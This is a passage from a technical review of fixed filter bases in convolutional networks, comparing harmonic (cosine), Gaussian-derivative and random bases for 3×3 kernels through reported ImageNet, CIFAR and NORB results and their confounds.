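| Cosine basis in the first layer only | 23.34 | 23.01 |
| Cosine basis in every layer with kernels larger than 1×1 | 23.58 | 22.98 |
| The same, with fewer patterns in the later layers | 23.71 | 23.21 |

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using the cosine basis in the first layer alone gives nearly all of the gain. Using it in the other spatial layers as well makes the result 0.24 points worse after 90 epochs and 0.03 points better after 100. The first layer has 7×7 kernels, so the ImageNet results provide hardly any evidence that a cosine basis helps 3×3 kernels.

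The first layer is also the only one with added normalisation. Cosine waves are close to the principal components of image patches, so dividing their responses by σ gives the layer inputs that are nearly uncorrelated and have equal variance. According to Chowers and Weiss, gradient descent learns fastest along the strongest components of the input. Normalising the cosine responses removes most of this imbalance in learning speed from the start.

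The cosine basis separates the high-variance directions in a patch from the low-variance ones, and normalisation can then rescale them. Normalising each pixel instead would change little, because pixels at different places in a patch already have similar variances. Whitening the image patches and training ordinary kernels on them would have the same effect as the cosine basis with normalisation, so that comparison would show whether cosines are needed. The ImageNet results include neither that control nor a harmonic first layer without normalisation.

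The gains for other classifiers vary:

- For ResNet-101, error fell from 22.63% to 21.45%. The first figure comes from a public model library, and that model has a max-pooling step that the harmonic version lacks, so this is not a controlled comparison.
- For VGG16 with batch normalisation, error fell from 25.86% to 25.55%, although the text of the paper gives an improvement of about 0.8 points.
- For a 101-layer SE-ResNeXt, a more elaborate residual network, error fell from 19.73% to 19.39%. On larger test images the two versions were level, at 18.49% and 18.48%.

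### Converting a trained network

One experiment compares the networks without the normalisation. Ulicny and colleagues took the ordinary ResNet-50 after 90 passes, rewrote its kernels as cosine coefficients and left out the normalisation in the first layer. Accuracy did not change, as expected from the algebra. Another five passes with a step size of 0.001 reduced the converted network's error from 24.36% to 24.06%. The ordinary network only reached 24.34% after the same five passes.

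The lengths of the patterns could explain this difference. The original training started with a step size of 0.1, which was divided by ten every 30 passes, so the ordinary network had already spent 30 passes at 0.001 and had little left to gain at that setting. If the converted network used patterns divided by their L1 norms, as the ImageNet models did, its 3×3 kernels took steps only 1/9 to 1/4 as large, and conversion would have acted like another reduction in step size for those layers. The normalisation after each layer does not cancel this factor, because conversion keeps the kernels at their original size and makes the coefficients larger.

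Reducing the step size late in training often lowers the error. The ordinary network's error fell from 24.36% after 90 passes to 23.83% after 100, and the published schedule would have divided the step size by ten again at pass 90. Training the ordinary network for five passes with a smaller step size would be a simple test of this explanation.

Ulicny and colleagues made a second comparison without added normalisation, this time on segmentation. They used ResNets as the main component of a segmentation network and measured how well the predicted regions overlapped with the correct ones on Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs.

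| Main component | Ordinary | Converted to the cosine basis | Harmonic from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.31 | 76.65 | 77.40 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.31 | 77.92 | 79.49 |

Conversion helped one network and hurt the other. Only the networks that were harmonic during ImageNet training improved in both cases, and those had the normalised first layer. Harmonic versions also raised average precision in object detection by 0.8 to 1.3 points on Pascal VOC and by 0.4 to 1.3 on the larger COCO dataset. These detectors started from the better ImageNet classifiers, so their gains largely reflect the same advantage.

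### Separating the basis from the normalisation

Experiments on smaller datasets include the missing control, a cosine basis without added normalisation. The table gives error rates in per cent, combining results from the 2018 paper with an ablation (a test that changes one part at a time) from the 2022 paper. The last column shows results when the first layer's responses are also normalised. NORB contains stereo photographs of toys in five categories, and WRN-16-4 is a smaller wide residual network.

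| Network and dataset | Layers changed | Ordinary | Cosine basis | Cosine basis with normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two convolution layers, NORB | First | 3.48 ± 0.50 | 2.40 ± 0.39 | 1.63 ± 0.19 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | First | 3.83 | 4.10 | 3.90 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | First | 19.13 | 19.17 | 18.80 |
| WRN-16-4, CIFAR-100 | First | 24.07 ± 0.24 | 23.79 ± 0.24 | 23.67 ± 0.12 |
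| WRN-16-4, CIFAR-100 | All | 24.07 ± 0.24 | 23.25 ± 0.25 | 23.21 ± 0.11 |

On NORB, the basis and the normalisation both seem to help. Some of the drop in error from 3.48% to 2.40% may come from the change of layout, because the harmonic network's first layer uses 4×4 patterns that move four pixels at a time, while the ordinary network's uses 5×5 kernels that move two. Normalisation also let Ulicny and colleagues use a training step size ten times as large. With three convolution layers and the same pooling in both cases, normalisation alone reduced the error from 2.56% to 1.14%.

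For WRN-28-10, the cosine basis without normalisation did no better than ordinary kernels. With normalisation it did better on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. The published gains for this network come from versions with dropout, which randomly switches off some values during training. With dropout, a harmonic first layer reduced the error from 3.91% to 3.64% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.75% to 18.57% on CIFAR-100. Using the basis in all layers gave 3.86% and 18.57%. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the difference between 3.91% and 3.86% is five images. The 2019 and 2022 papers leave out the ordinary network without dropout, whose CIFAR-10 error of 3.83% was lower than the 3.86% of the fully harmonic network with dropout.

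The best evidence for an effect without added normalisation comes from WRN-16-4. When Ulicny and colleagues changed only the layers after the first, where they never normalise the responses, the error fell from 24.07% to 23.22%. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the difference is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of basis alone cannot explain the difference either. These networks are trained like the original wide residual networks, by gradient descent with momentum and weight decay. Under this procedure, the three-line derivation predicts no difference if the patterns have unit length and the random starts match. Something else must differ, most likely the pattern lengths or the spread of the starting kernels. The ablation varies which layers use the basis and whether the first layer has normalisation, but not the pattern lengths.

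Two further runs would settle this. The first would use the same blocks with unit-length patterns and matched starting kernels, which should remove the gain. The second would train ordinary kernels with the step sizes, decay and starting variances that the L1-normalised patterns imply, which should reproduce it. If it did, ordinary networks could get the same benefit from better training settings.

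The gain is also not universal. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, Ulicny and colleagues measured 95.61% accuracy for an ordinary WRN-16-8 and 95.62% for the harmonic version.

### Small training sets

Ulicny and colleagues argue that preset patterns reduce overfitting when there are few training images. A complete basis does not reduce the number of learned weights or the range of possible kernels, so any such benefit must again come from the training process.

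Harmonic networks show their clearest gains when training data is limited. Trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the harmonic WRN-16-8 reached 58.2% accuracy, against 52.2% for the ordinary network. With 1,000 images the figures were 67.0% and 62.8%, and with the full training set the gap disappeared. The harmonic networks normalise the first layer's responses. These tests did not include a version without that step, so they do not show how much the normalisation contributes.

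A test on MNIST comes closer to isolating the effect of the cosine patterns by adding a third network, which has the same structure as the harmonic one but uses spatial filters that start out random and change during training. With 300 images, the median error over 21 runs was 3.71% for the harmonic network, 3.90% for the ordinary one and 4.67% for the third. With all 60,000 images, the errors were 0.38%, 0.44% and 0.46%. If "the same structure" includes the normalised first layer, normalisation cannot explain the advantage of fixed cosine patterns over learned filters. But the third network multiplies two sets of learned weights, which makes it harder to train from a few hundred images, and its result is weak evidence about ordinary kernels.

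Results on STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images, show how much the comparison between harmonic and ordinary networks can depend on training settings. With batches of 128 images, the harmonic network reached 88.1%, while a similar ordinary network had a published accuracy of 87.26% with additional data augmentation. With batches of 32, the harmonic network reached 90.45% and the ordinary one 87.29%. The change in batch size widened the gap from under one percentage point to more than three.

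The largest gains come from removing the average pattern from the first layer, so that adding a constant to every pixel no longer affects the result. Ulicny and colleagues tested this by training networks on NORB images taken under one type of lighting and testing them under others. The error fell from 26.3% to 10.2% for networks trained on bright images, from 30.2% to 18.0% for those trained on standard images, and from 31.2% to 18.9% for those trained on dark images. Random changes of brightness and contrast during training narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

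When Ulicny and colleagues kept the average pattern, the harmonic network did surprisingly poorly compared with the ordinary one, even with normalisation. The improvement therefore came from ignoring overall brightness, which ordinary kernels can also do if their weights must sum to zero. The size of the gap also depends on which networks are compared. Among networks with similar errors under familiar lighting, the harmonic versions were only 1.4 to 4.2 points better.

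### Dropping the high frequencies

A network built on the cosine basis can be made smaller by leaving out the finer patterns, but it can then no longer form every kernel, as it can with the complete basis. Ulicny and colleagues keep the patterns whose two frequencies, each 0, 1 or 2, add up to less than a limit λ. Setting λ = 3 keeps the average, the two gradients, the xy pattern and the two second differences, while λ = 2 keeps only the average and the gradients.

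They trained WRN-28-10 with these limits in every layer except the first, which kept all nine patterns. For comparison, they used ordinary networks with fewer channels and a similar number of weights.

| Network | Learned weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-100 error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmonic, nine patterns | 36.5 | 3.86 | 18.57 |
| Harmonic, six patterns | 24.4 | 3.84 | 18.58 |
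| Ordinary, eight times the usual width | 23.4 | 4.01 | 19.38 |
| Harmonic, three patterns | 12.3 | 4.25 | 19.97 |
| Ordinary, six times the usual width | 13.1 | 4.09 | 20.17 |

The comparisons between harmonic networks are the least confounded, because the networks share the same first layer and pattern lengths. Removing the three finest patterns did not measurably raise the error. Removing three more raised it by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.4 on CIFAR-100, so at least some of the xy and second-difference patterns matter. At that size, cutting patterns was not clearly better than cutting channels, since each did better on one dataset.

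Deeper layers rely less on the fine patterns. In the network with all nine patterns, trained on CIFAR-10, the averaging pattern received 12% of the total absolute weight in the first layer, 23% in the second and 54% in the last. The first figure is not strictly comparable, because the weights in that layer multiply normalised responses. This trend agrees with the survey by Gavrikov and Keuper, in which the variance of kernels becomes more concentrated with depth.

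Ulicny and colleagues therefore also tried removing more patterns in deeper layers. In ResNet-50, they used all nine patterns in the early layers, six in the middle layers and three in the last layers. This removed 23% of the network's weights and raised the ImageNet error from 22.98% to 23.21%. They also removed patterns in a similar way from an already trained WRN-28-10, without training it further. They could remove over 20% of its weights without losing accuracy on CIFAR-100, and removing 45% lowered accuracy by less than one point.

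Shortening the kernels of a trained ResNet-50 did more damage, raising its ImageNet error by 6.3 points. After five more passes through the data, the error was only 0.26 points above the original network's. Trained kernels in this network do use the finer patterns, but the network can quickly adapt to losing them. A component's share of the variance in trained kernels therefore does not reliably predict how much worse a network would perform if it had never had that component.

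Very small networks can also work without some patterns. A harmonic network for NORB with 131,000 weights had an error of 1.17%. Limiting it to six patterns cut the weights to under 88,000 and raised the error to 1.34%. Limiting it to three cut the weights to under 45,000 and raised the error to 1.64%.

Using fewer patterns reduces the number of stored weights, but not always the computing time. The two-stage block needs less computation when it has fewer patterns. On a CPU, the three-pattern WRN-28-10 took 51 milliseconds per image, compared with 97 for the ordinary network. The merged form builds a full 3×3 kernel from the remaining patterns, so the convolution needs as much computation as before.

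Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Harmonic Neural Networks With Compound Discrete Cosine Transform Filters*, shrink the recombination step instead. Several output channels share the same learned weights, which in their main setting leaves 1/18 as many weights as in an ordinary 3×3 layer. They also add "compound" patterns made from parts of neighbouring cosine patterns, for up to 25 patterns in total. Since 3×3 patterns have only nine dimensions, the additional ones cannot give a layer with free recombination weights any new kernels, but they can help when channels must share weights. Lu and colleagues describe the original harmonic networks as having far fewer parameters than ordinary ones, but their formula gives both the same number when the block uses all nine patterns. They normalise the pattern responses in every block, so comparing their networks with ordinary ones mixes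 the effects of the patterns, the normalisation and the sharing.

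## Networks that keep only some basis filters

A network whose layers combine fewer than nine patterns cannot form every 3×3 kernel, which can lower its accuracy. With the six lowest-frequency cosine patterns, or six similar ones, accuracy falls by between zero and 1.4 percentage points in most experiments. With only the average and the two gradients, several well-known classifiers lose four to six points. The drop also depends on whether the network had already learned to use the missing patterns.

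### Three ways to remove patterns

The quickest test is to remove some basis filters from a trained network's kernels and measure its accuracy without retraining. The other weights were tuned to the full kernels, so this measures how much that particular network relies on the removed filters. Retraining the network after the removal shows whether the remaining weights can adapt. Training a new network with the smaller basis shows whether a network can learn the task without the removed filters.

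The three results can differ widely. In the ResNet-50 experiments by Ulicny and colleagues, the loss was 6.3 points immediately after the cut but only about a quarter of a point in the other two tests.

In all three tests, keeping fewer patterns also reduces the number of learned weights. A layer keeps two thirds of its weights with six patterns and one third with three. Some of the loss may come from having fewer weights, regardless of which patterns are kept. Separating the two effects requires a comparison with a different set containing the same number of patterns.

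### The kernel that copies its input

A short basis excludes the kernel with a 1 at the centre and 0 everywhere else, which a layer can use to pass its input on unchanged. The centre-only kernels in adversarially robust networks have this shape, with 1/9 of their energy in the average, 4/9 in the two second differences combined and 4/9 in the finest pattern.

A basis made of the average and the two gradients therefore keeps 1/9 of this kernel's energy, and the six patterns of order up to two keep 5/9. The closest kernel that three patterns can form has 1/9 in every cell, which is a blur. The closest one that six patterns can form is, in ninths:

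```
−1   2  −1
 2   5   2
−1   2  −1
```

The kernel above is much sharper than the blur. The six patterns can reproduce any quadratic function of position on the grid, and the kernel in effect fits a quadratic surface to the nine inputs and outputs the surface's height at the centre. If the inputs already lie on a quadratic surface, the kernel copies the central value exactly.

A kernel can lose most of its energy without much change in its output. The table uses the earlier model of image patches, in which neighbouring values have correlation ρ and the horizontal and vertical correlations multiply. It shows how much the output changes when the closest available kernel replaces the pass-through kernel, measured as the variance of the change divided by the variance of the original output.

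| Correlation between neighbours | Three patterns | Six patterns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 0.2% |

With independent inputs, the change in the output equals the missing energy, 8/9 or 4/9. Smooth inputs contain little fine detail, so the shorter basis loses little. The energy a cut removes is therefore a poor predictor of how much the output changes.

### What depth can restore

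Several restricted layers in a row can form responses that none of them can form alone. Applying the central difference (1, 0, −1) twice gives

(1, 0, −1) then (1, 0, −1) = (1, 0, −2, 0, 1)

which is a second difference spread over five positions instead of three. Two layers of gradients can thus detect curvature, even though neither has a second-difference pattern.

Most networks set negative values to zero between layers, which would destroy half of the intermediate result. A layer can avoid this loss by using an extra output channel, with the gradient kernel in one channel and its negative in the other. The next layer subtracts the second channel from the first to recover the full signal.

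The wide second difference does not fully replace the narrow one. On a row of values that alternates between +1 and −1, the kernel (1, −2, 1) gives ±4, its strongest possible response to values of that size. The central difference gives 0 there, because the two values it subtracts are equal, and so does any sequence of layers that includes it. Of the three patterns, only the average responds to a checkerboard, and its response is 1/9 as strong as on a flat area of the same amplitude. After two layers the ratio is 1/81. A stack of layers limited to these three patterns therefore suppresses the finest detail, unless the step that zeroes negative values regenerates some of it. Adding the second-difference patterns removes this limit, because they respond to a checkerboard and give 0 on a flat area.

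A ResNet can preserve detail without pass-through 3×3 kernels because its skip connections add a block's input to its output. ResNet-50 also has many 1×1 layers, which removing basis filters does not affect. VGG16 has no skip connections, and all 13 of its convolution layers use 3×3 kernels. Removing basis filters should therefore degrade VGG16 more than ResNet-50.

### Three cosine patterns in VGG16 and ResNet50

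Frija-Altarac and Toews applied the cut-and-retrain test to versions of both networks already trained on ImageNet. They wrote each 3×3 kernel as a sum of cosine patterns, kept only the few patterns with the lowest frequencies, and retrained their coefficients for eight passes through the data with a very small step size, 0.00001.

The average and the two gradients hold 79% of the kernels' energy in VGG16 and 62% in ResNet50. Removing everything else reduced accuracy sharply, but after retraining, VGG16 reached about 92% of its original accuracy and ResNet50 about 94%. ResNet50 lost more energy but recovered more of its accuracy, as one would expect from its skip connections and 1×1 layers. It also kept its first layer intact, because that layer has 7×7 kernels.

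The loss looks small when expressed as a percentage of the original accuracy. Ulicny and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracies of around 75% for VGG16 and ResNet50 networks. From that starting point, VGG16 would lose about 6 percentage points and ResNet50 about 4.5. VGG16's error rate would rise from 25% to 31%, or roughly a quarter more mistakes.

Eight passes at such a small step size may not have been enough for a full recovery, so longer retraining could shrink these losses. But there is no figure for the uncut networks after the same eight passes, and they might have improved too. Part of ResNet50's recovery may also have had little to do with learning. Its normalisation steps store the mean and spread of each channel, and these values are no longer correct once the kernels change. Updating them without changing any weights would show how much of the early damage they cause.

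### Fewer cosine patterns from the start

Frija-Altarac and Toews also trained VGG16 and ResNet20, a small residual network, from scratch on CIFAR-100. The networks learned cosine coefficients, as in the merged form of the harmonic block. In *DCT-Conv*, Chęciński and Wawrzyński (2020) likewise trained cosine coefficients and switched some of them off.

Adding patterns from the lowest frequency upwards shows how much each group contributes to accuracy. Frija-Altarac's master's thesis (2025), which has the same title as the joint paper, also includes a test of VGG16 with only the highest-frequency patterns kept. The table gives accuracy in per cent; random guessing would reach 1%.

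| Patterns kept | VGG16, lowest | VGG16, highest | ResNet20, lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32.47 | 2.73 | 43.01 |
| 3 | 66.64 | 30.6 | 62.77 |
| 4 | 68.23 | – | 64.13 |
| 5 | – | 48.4 | – |
| 6 | 71.62 | 53.5 | 66.75 |
| 8 | 72.94 | 65.7 | 67.59 |
| 9 | 72.99 | 72.99 | 68.05 |

With three patterns, VGG16 loses 6.35 points and ResNet20 loses 5.28. Adding the fourth pattern, xy, recovers about 1.5 points in each. Adding the two second differences recovers another 3.4 points in VGG16 and 2.6 in ResNet20, leaving losses of 1.37 and 1.30. The remaining ResNet20 loss is only a little larger than the standard deviation between its runs with nine patterns, which is 1.04 points. Frija-Altarac and Toews chose the training settings that best suited the full basis, so the smaller bases may be at a slight disadvantage.

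Dropping only the finest pattern lowers VGG16's accuracy by 0.05 points, well within the spread between runs. That pattern holds 4/9 of the pass-through kernel's energy, and a network without it cannot copy its input exactly, so VGG16 evidently does not need exact copies on this task. The two third-order patterns are zero at the centre, so they contribute nothing to the pass-through kernel. Adding them still raises VGG16's accuracy by 1.3 points, so they must be useful for something other than copying.

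The number of weights does not fully explain the results. The three lowest patterns give 66.6% and the three highest give 30.6%, although both networks learn the same number of weights. The average is especially valuable. Without it, every kernel sums to zero and gives no response to a flat area, and the other eight patterns together do slightly worse than just the average and two gradients.

VGG16 reaches 91% of its baseline accuracy with only the three lowest patterns, and 73% with only the other six. Each percentage measures how well the network performs with a given set of patterns. Frija-Altarac and Toews describe the three lowest patterns as accounting for 91% of the accuracy, which suggests shares of a whole, but the two percentages add up to 164% because one set can make up for much of what is lost when the other is removed.

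The single-pattern results fit the argument about skip connections. VGG16 does better than ResNet20 when both have nine patterns, but falls ten points behind when both have only the average. A residual block can detect detail by subtracting a blurred input from the original, whereas VGG16 can only keep blurring. The two networks also differ in other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at most.

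Frija-Altarac and Toews present these experiments as part of a physical analogy. They split each kernel into a symmetric part and an "odd" remainder, which in practice is mostly the gradients. When an isolated bright pixel passes through an averaging kernel, it spreads out without moving. A gradient kernel followed by the removal of negative values shifts it sideways. They compare the symmetric part to the rest energy of a particle and the odd part to its momentum, and define

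β² = odd energy / total energy

where β stands for speed as a fraction of the maximum. In their simulations 3×3 kernels follow this relation closely, while 5×5 gradient kernels never reach the maximum speed. Shukla and Toews extend the analogy to Schrödinger's equation and the expansion of the universe. The accuracy figures neither rely on the analogy nor test it.

### Gaussian derivatives as a short basis

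Cosines are not the only choice for a short basis, and once a network drops some patterns, the choice of family determines which kernels it can still form. Jacobsen, van Gemert and colleagues (2016), in *Structured Receptive Fields in CNNs*, used derivatives of a Gaussian. In one dimension, the derivative of order m is

Gₘ(x; σ) = (−1 / (σ√2))ᵐ × Hₘ(x / (σ√2)) × G(x; σ)

Here G is the Gaussian, σ is its width, and Hₘ is the Hermite polynomial of degree m. The first three polynomials are H₀(z) = 1, H₁(z) = 2z and H₂(z) = 4z² − 2. The first derivative of G is −x/σ² times G, and the second is (x² − σ²)/σ⁴ times G. The paper's formula has a different constant in front, which only rescales each filter. Multiplying a horizontal derivative by a vertical one gives a two-dimensional filter, and there are (M + 1)(M + 2)/2 such filters up to total order M.

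The filters stay fixed, and the network learns only the weights for summing them, with separate weights for each pair of input and output channels. Jacobsen and colleagues expected low-order filters to be enough because studies of human vision suggest that people do not perceive local variation beyond the third or fourth order.

They built this basis into Network in Network, a classifier with only four spatial convolution layers, which alternate with 1×1 layers. The first tests used the 100 largest ImageNet classes, about 130,000 images. In the multi-scale version, the first layer has filters of four widths (σ = 1, 2, 4 and 8), and each later layer drops the widest. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

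| Highest order | Filters per width | One width | Several widths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 44.83 | 57.21 |
| 2 | 6 | 61.24 | 67.56 |
| 3 | 10 | 63.64 | 69.65 |
| 4 | 15 | 62.92 | 68.95 |

The ordinary network reached 67.30%. The third-order basis with several widths beat it by 2.35 points with slightly fewer learned weights, and going to fourth order brought no further gain.

With one width, the network scored 18.8 points lower with first-order filters than with third-order ones, about three times what VGG16 lost on CIFAR-100 with three patterns instead of nine. This network has only four spatial layers, compared with 13 in VGG16, so depth has less opportunity to compensate for the missing filters. The comparison is loose, though, because the first-order network also had only a third as many weights as the third-order one, and its filters are of a different kind from VGG16's.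 A Gaussian with σ = 8 extends over dozens of pixels, so these tests are about smooth filters in general and provide little evidence about 3×3 kernels.

In Jacobsen and colleagues' fourth-order network, the learned weights became smaller as the order rose, and the plain Gaussian had relatively large weights in the higher layers. This agrees with the survey of trained kernels, where the variance is concentrated on fewer components in deep layers.

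### Large and small training sets

With a fixed smooth basis, the network doesn't have to learn that images are smooth, which should help most when there are few training images. Jacobsen and colleagues tested this by reducing the number of ImageNet classes. They used the third-order network with several widths and a larger version of it, which has one more layer and 10 million weights.

| Classes | Training images | Ordinary network | Third-order basis | Larger third-order network |
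| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1.2 million | 56.78 | 50.08 | 54.04 |
| 100 | 130,000 | 67.30 | 69.65 | 70.78 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 76.97 | 85.00 | 83.36 |

On the full dataset, the fixed basis loses 6.7 points, or 2.7 in the larger network, though the paper's text gives the latter as 2.98. On ten classes, it gains 8.0 points, or 6.4 in the larger network. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that very large datasets contain information their basis does not capture.

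The results support that, but an easier task could also explain part of the change, because the number of classes falls along with the number of images. Keeping all 1,000 classes and using fewer images of each would separate the two effects.

Results on small datasets provide some further evidence. On reduced versions of MNIST, a network with a third-order basis did better than two ordinary networks and matched a scattering network, which has fixed wavelet filters and learns only its final classifier. On the harder CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, learned combinations of the basis filters did better than the scattering network, with 86.3% against 82.3% on CIFAR-10 and 63.8% against 56.8% on CIFAR-100. In a test on 150 brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, a three-dimensional version reached 97.8%, while an ordinary network of the same depth reached 84.2%. The ordinary network's training was unstable,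 which probably exaggerates the gap.

### Six Gaussian patterns for 3×3 kernels

*Analyzing Filters Toward Efficient ConvNet*, a 2018 paper by Takumi Kobayashi, applies Gaussian derivatives directly to 3×3 kernels. Kobayashi computed the main components of VGG16's kernels by singular value decomposition and compared the first six with Gaussian derivatives up to second order. The two sets look much alike.

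The filters he used are "steerable", meaning that a sum of a few of them can produce a rotated copy of any one. Kobayashi's *Supplementary material for Analyzing Filters Toward Efficient ConvNet* gives the construction:

1. Start with the Gaussian, sampled on the grid and scaled to unit length.
2. For each order n, take the nth derivative along n + 1 evenly spaced directions.
3. From each new filter, subtract its overlap with all the earlier filters, then scale the remainder to unit length.

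The third step makes the filters orthonormal without changing which kernels they can form together.

To choose the order and the width, Kobayashi fitted these filters to the kernels of 12 networks trained on ImageNet, including VGG16, GoogLeNet and three ResNets. He measured the share of the kernels' energy that the filters missed:

error = 1 − (energy of the fitted kernels) / (energy of the original kernels)

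For kernels of size 2r + 1, using derivatives up to order 2r with σ² = (r + 1)/2 brought the average error below 10%. For 3×3 kernels, this means σ = 1 and six of the nine possible patterns. Kernels of size 5×5 use 15 of 25 patterns, and 7×7 kernels use 28 of 49. Random 3×3 kernels would have an error of 33% with six patterns, so the trained ones fit much better than chance.

The six Gaussian patterns span a different set of kernels from the six lowest cosine patterns. Because the Gaussian is highest at the centre, the Gaussian patterns approximate the pass-through kernel more closely, keeping 82% of its energy compared with 56% for the cosines. The Gaussian and its two first derivatives alone keep 33%, compared with 11% for the three lowest cosines.

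Kobayashi then trained networks from scratch on ImageNet. Most of the detailed comparisons use VGG-M, which has one layer of 7×7 kernels, one of 5×5 and three of 3×3. The table gives top-5 error, the percentage of images whose correct label is not among the network's five highest-scoring labels. Every network except the ordinary one has 28 patterns in the 7×7 layer and 15 in the 5×5 layer.

| Basis | Patterns in the 3×3 layers | Top-5 error |
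| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary kernels | 9 | 12.96 |
| Orthonormal steerable | 9 | 13.12 |
| Orthonormal steerable | 6 | 13.19 |
| Orthonormal steerable | 3 | 13.93 |
| Steerable, not orthogonal | 6 | 13.64 |
| Random orthonormal | 6 | 13.65 |

The shorter basis raises the error by 0.23 points overall, mostly because of the larger kernels. Reducing the 3×3 layers from nine basis filters to six adds only 0.07 points, but reducing them from six to three adds another 0.74.

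A difference of 0.07 points is too small to interpret. The error rose by 0.07 points when Kobayashi used 36 patterns instead of 28 in the 7×7 layer, and by 0.11 when he used 21 instead of 15 in the 5×5 layer. The larger bases can form every kernel that the smaller ones can, so these increases must come from training. The change in error between six patterns and three is several times larger and probably real.

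The random basis has as many learned weights as the steerable one but does 0.46 points worse, so the low-order derivatives are a better choice of six patterns than an arbitrary set. However, steerable filters that are not orthogonal do as badly as the random basis, although they can form the same kernels as the orthonormal ones. The coordinates in which a network learns can therefore have as large an effect as the kernels it can form, as they can with a complete basis.

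Deeper networks with 3×3 kernels gave similar results. With six patterns, top-5 error rose from 7.88% to 8.24% in VGG16, from 7.97% to 8.03% in VGG19 and from 6.35% to 6.42% in ResNet-50. VGG19 is VGG16 with three more layers, so the difference between their increases, 0.36 and 0.06 points, shows roughly how much such figures vary by chance.

Kobayashi also found that the six patterns fitted the kernels of ResNet-50's last stage unusually well. He took this as a sign that the stage was redundant and replaced it with a much simpler one, which scores each position separately and averages the scores. The network shrank by about 40% and its error fell slightly, from 6.35% to 6.23%. The patterns fitted the earlier stages less well, and adding 5×5 kernels there reduced the error further, to 5.22%, with the network at about its original size. In this network, at least, the quality of the fit was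 a useful guide to where spatial variety matters, although a low energy loss does not generally guarantee a low accuracy loss.

### Gaussian derivatives with skip connections

More recent networks use a short Gaussian basis for another purpose, to recognise objects at sizes that did not occur in training. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, build each kernel as a sum of derivatives up to order N. Apart from fixed factors, it has the form

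w(x; σ) = Σ C(α) × σ^|α| × g(α)(x; σ)

where α specifies how often to differentiate in each direction, |α| is the total order, g(α) is the corresponding Gaussian derivative and C(α) is a learned weight. The factor σ^|α| makes responses comparable across sizes. If an image becomes twice as large, its slopes halve and its second derivatives fall to a quarter. Doubling σ multiplies the first-order terms by two and the second-order terms by four, which cancels the change. The same learned weights can therefore serve at every width.

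Earlier networks of this type had no skip connections. Perzanowski and Lindeberg add them. Their simplest block adds the filtered input to the original input, then sets negative values to zero. They report that this allows much deeper networks with substantially higher accuracy. Skip connections mainly make deep networks easier to train, but they also supply the pass-through kernel, which a short basis of smooth filters cannot form.

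Residual connections may explain how these networks can manage without the average. A residual network always adds the unfiltered input back, so its derivative filters do not have to carry the local brightness. In the higher layers, the plain Gaussian term is optional, though including it helped in some tests on STL-10, a small photograph dataset. VGG16, which has no residual connections, lost 7.3 points on CIFAR-100 when it had no averaging pattern.

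Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained networks on images of one size and tested them on copies rescaled over a factor of four, and accuracy remained good across that range. A version with depthwise convolutions used fewer weights and less computation and was still reasonably accurate. The short basis is part of a mathematical guarantee about how these networks handle changes in size, and saving weights is a side benefit.

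### Losses by basis size and test

The table lists the main results in percentage points. Rows marked "top-5" are not directly comparable with the others, because top-5 errors are much smaller. The VGG-M losses are relative to the network with nine patterns in its 3×3 layers and the same larger kernels. The ImageNet figures for three cosine patterns assume an original accuracy of 75%.

| Network and data | Patterns kept | Test | Loss | Source |
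| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Shortened cosine basis | Cut only | 6.3 | Ulicny and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Shortened cosine basis | Cut, then five passes | 0.26 | Ulicny and colleagues |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 3 cosine | Cut, then eight passes | About 6 | Frija-Altarac and Toews |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 3 cosine | Cut, then eight passes | About 4.5 | Frija-Altarac and Toews |
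| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 3 cosine | From scratch | 6.35 | Frija-Altarac and Toews |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 6 cosine | From scratch | 1.37 | Frija-Altarac and Toews |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 3 cosine | From scratch | 5.28 | Frija-Altarac and Toews |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 6 cosine | From scratch | 1.30 | Frija-Altarac and Toews |
| VGG-M, ImageNet | 3 Gaussian | From scratch | 0.81 (top-5) | Kobayashi |
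| VGG-M, ImageNet | 6 Gaussian | From scratch | 0.07 (top-5) | Kobayashi |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 6 Gaussian | From scratch | 0.36 (top-5) | Kobayashi |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 6 Gaussian | From scratch | 0.07 (top-5) | Kobayashi |
| Larger third-order network, 1,000 ImageNet classes | 10 Gaussian per width | From scratch | 2.74 | Jacobsen and colleagues |
| Larger third-order network, 10 ImageNet classes | 10 Gaussian per width | From scratch | Gain of 6.39 | Jacobsen and colleagues |

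## Learned and random bases compared with fixed ones

Six derivative patterns beat six random ones in Kobayashi's experiment, but with nine patterns the choice doesn't affect which kernels a network can form. Consistent with this, other experiments found that frozen random kernels come close to trained ones when a network can mix many of them. In the most direct test, they fall behind once each input channel has fewer than five patterns. This shows that a good small basis helps, but not that its patterns have to be derivatives.

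### What random patterns can reproduce

Nine random 3×3 kernels span the whole nine-dimensional space unless one is an exact linear combination of the others, which has probability zero when the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution. A layer that adds up nine random kernels with learned weights can therefore form any 3×3 kernel, just as it can with nine cosine patterns.

With r random patterns, where r is less than nine, the layer can reproduce on average r/9 of any given kernel's energy. Three random patterns keep 33% of the energy, whereas the best three for the survey's kernels keep about 70%. This 37-percentage-point difference is the largest for any number of patterns, and it shrinks to 10 points with eight.

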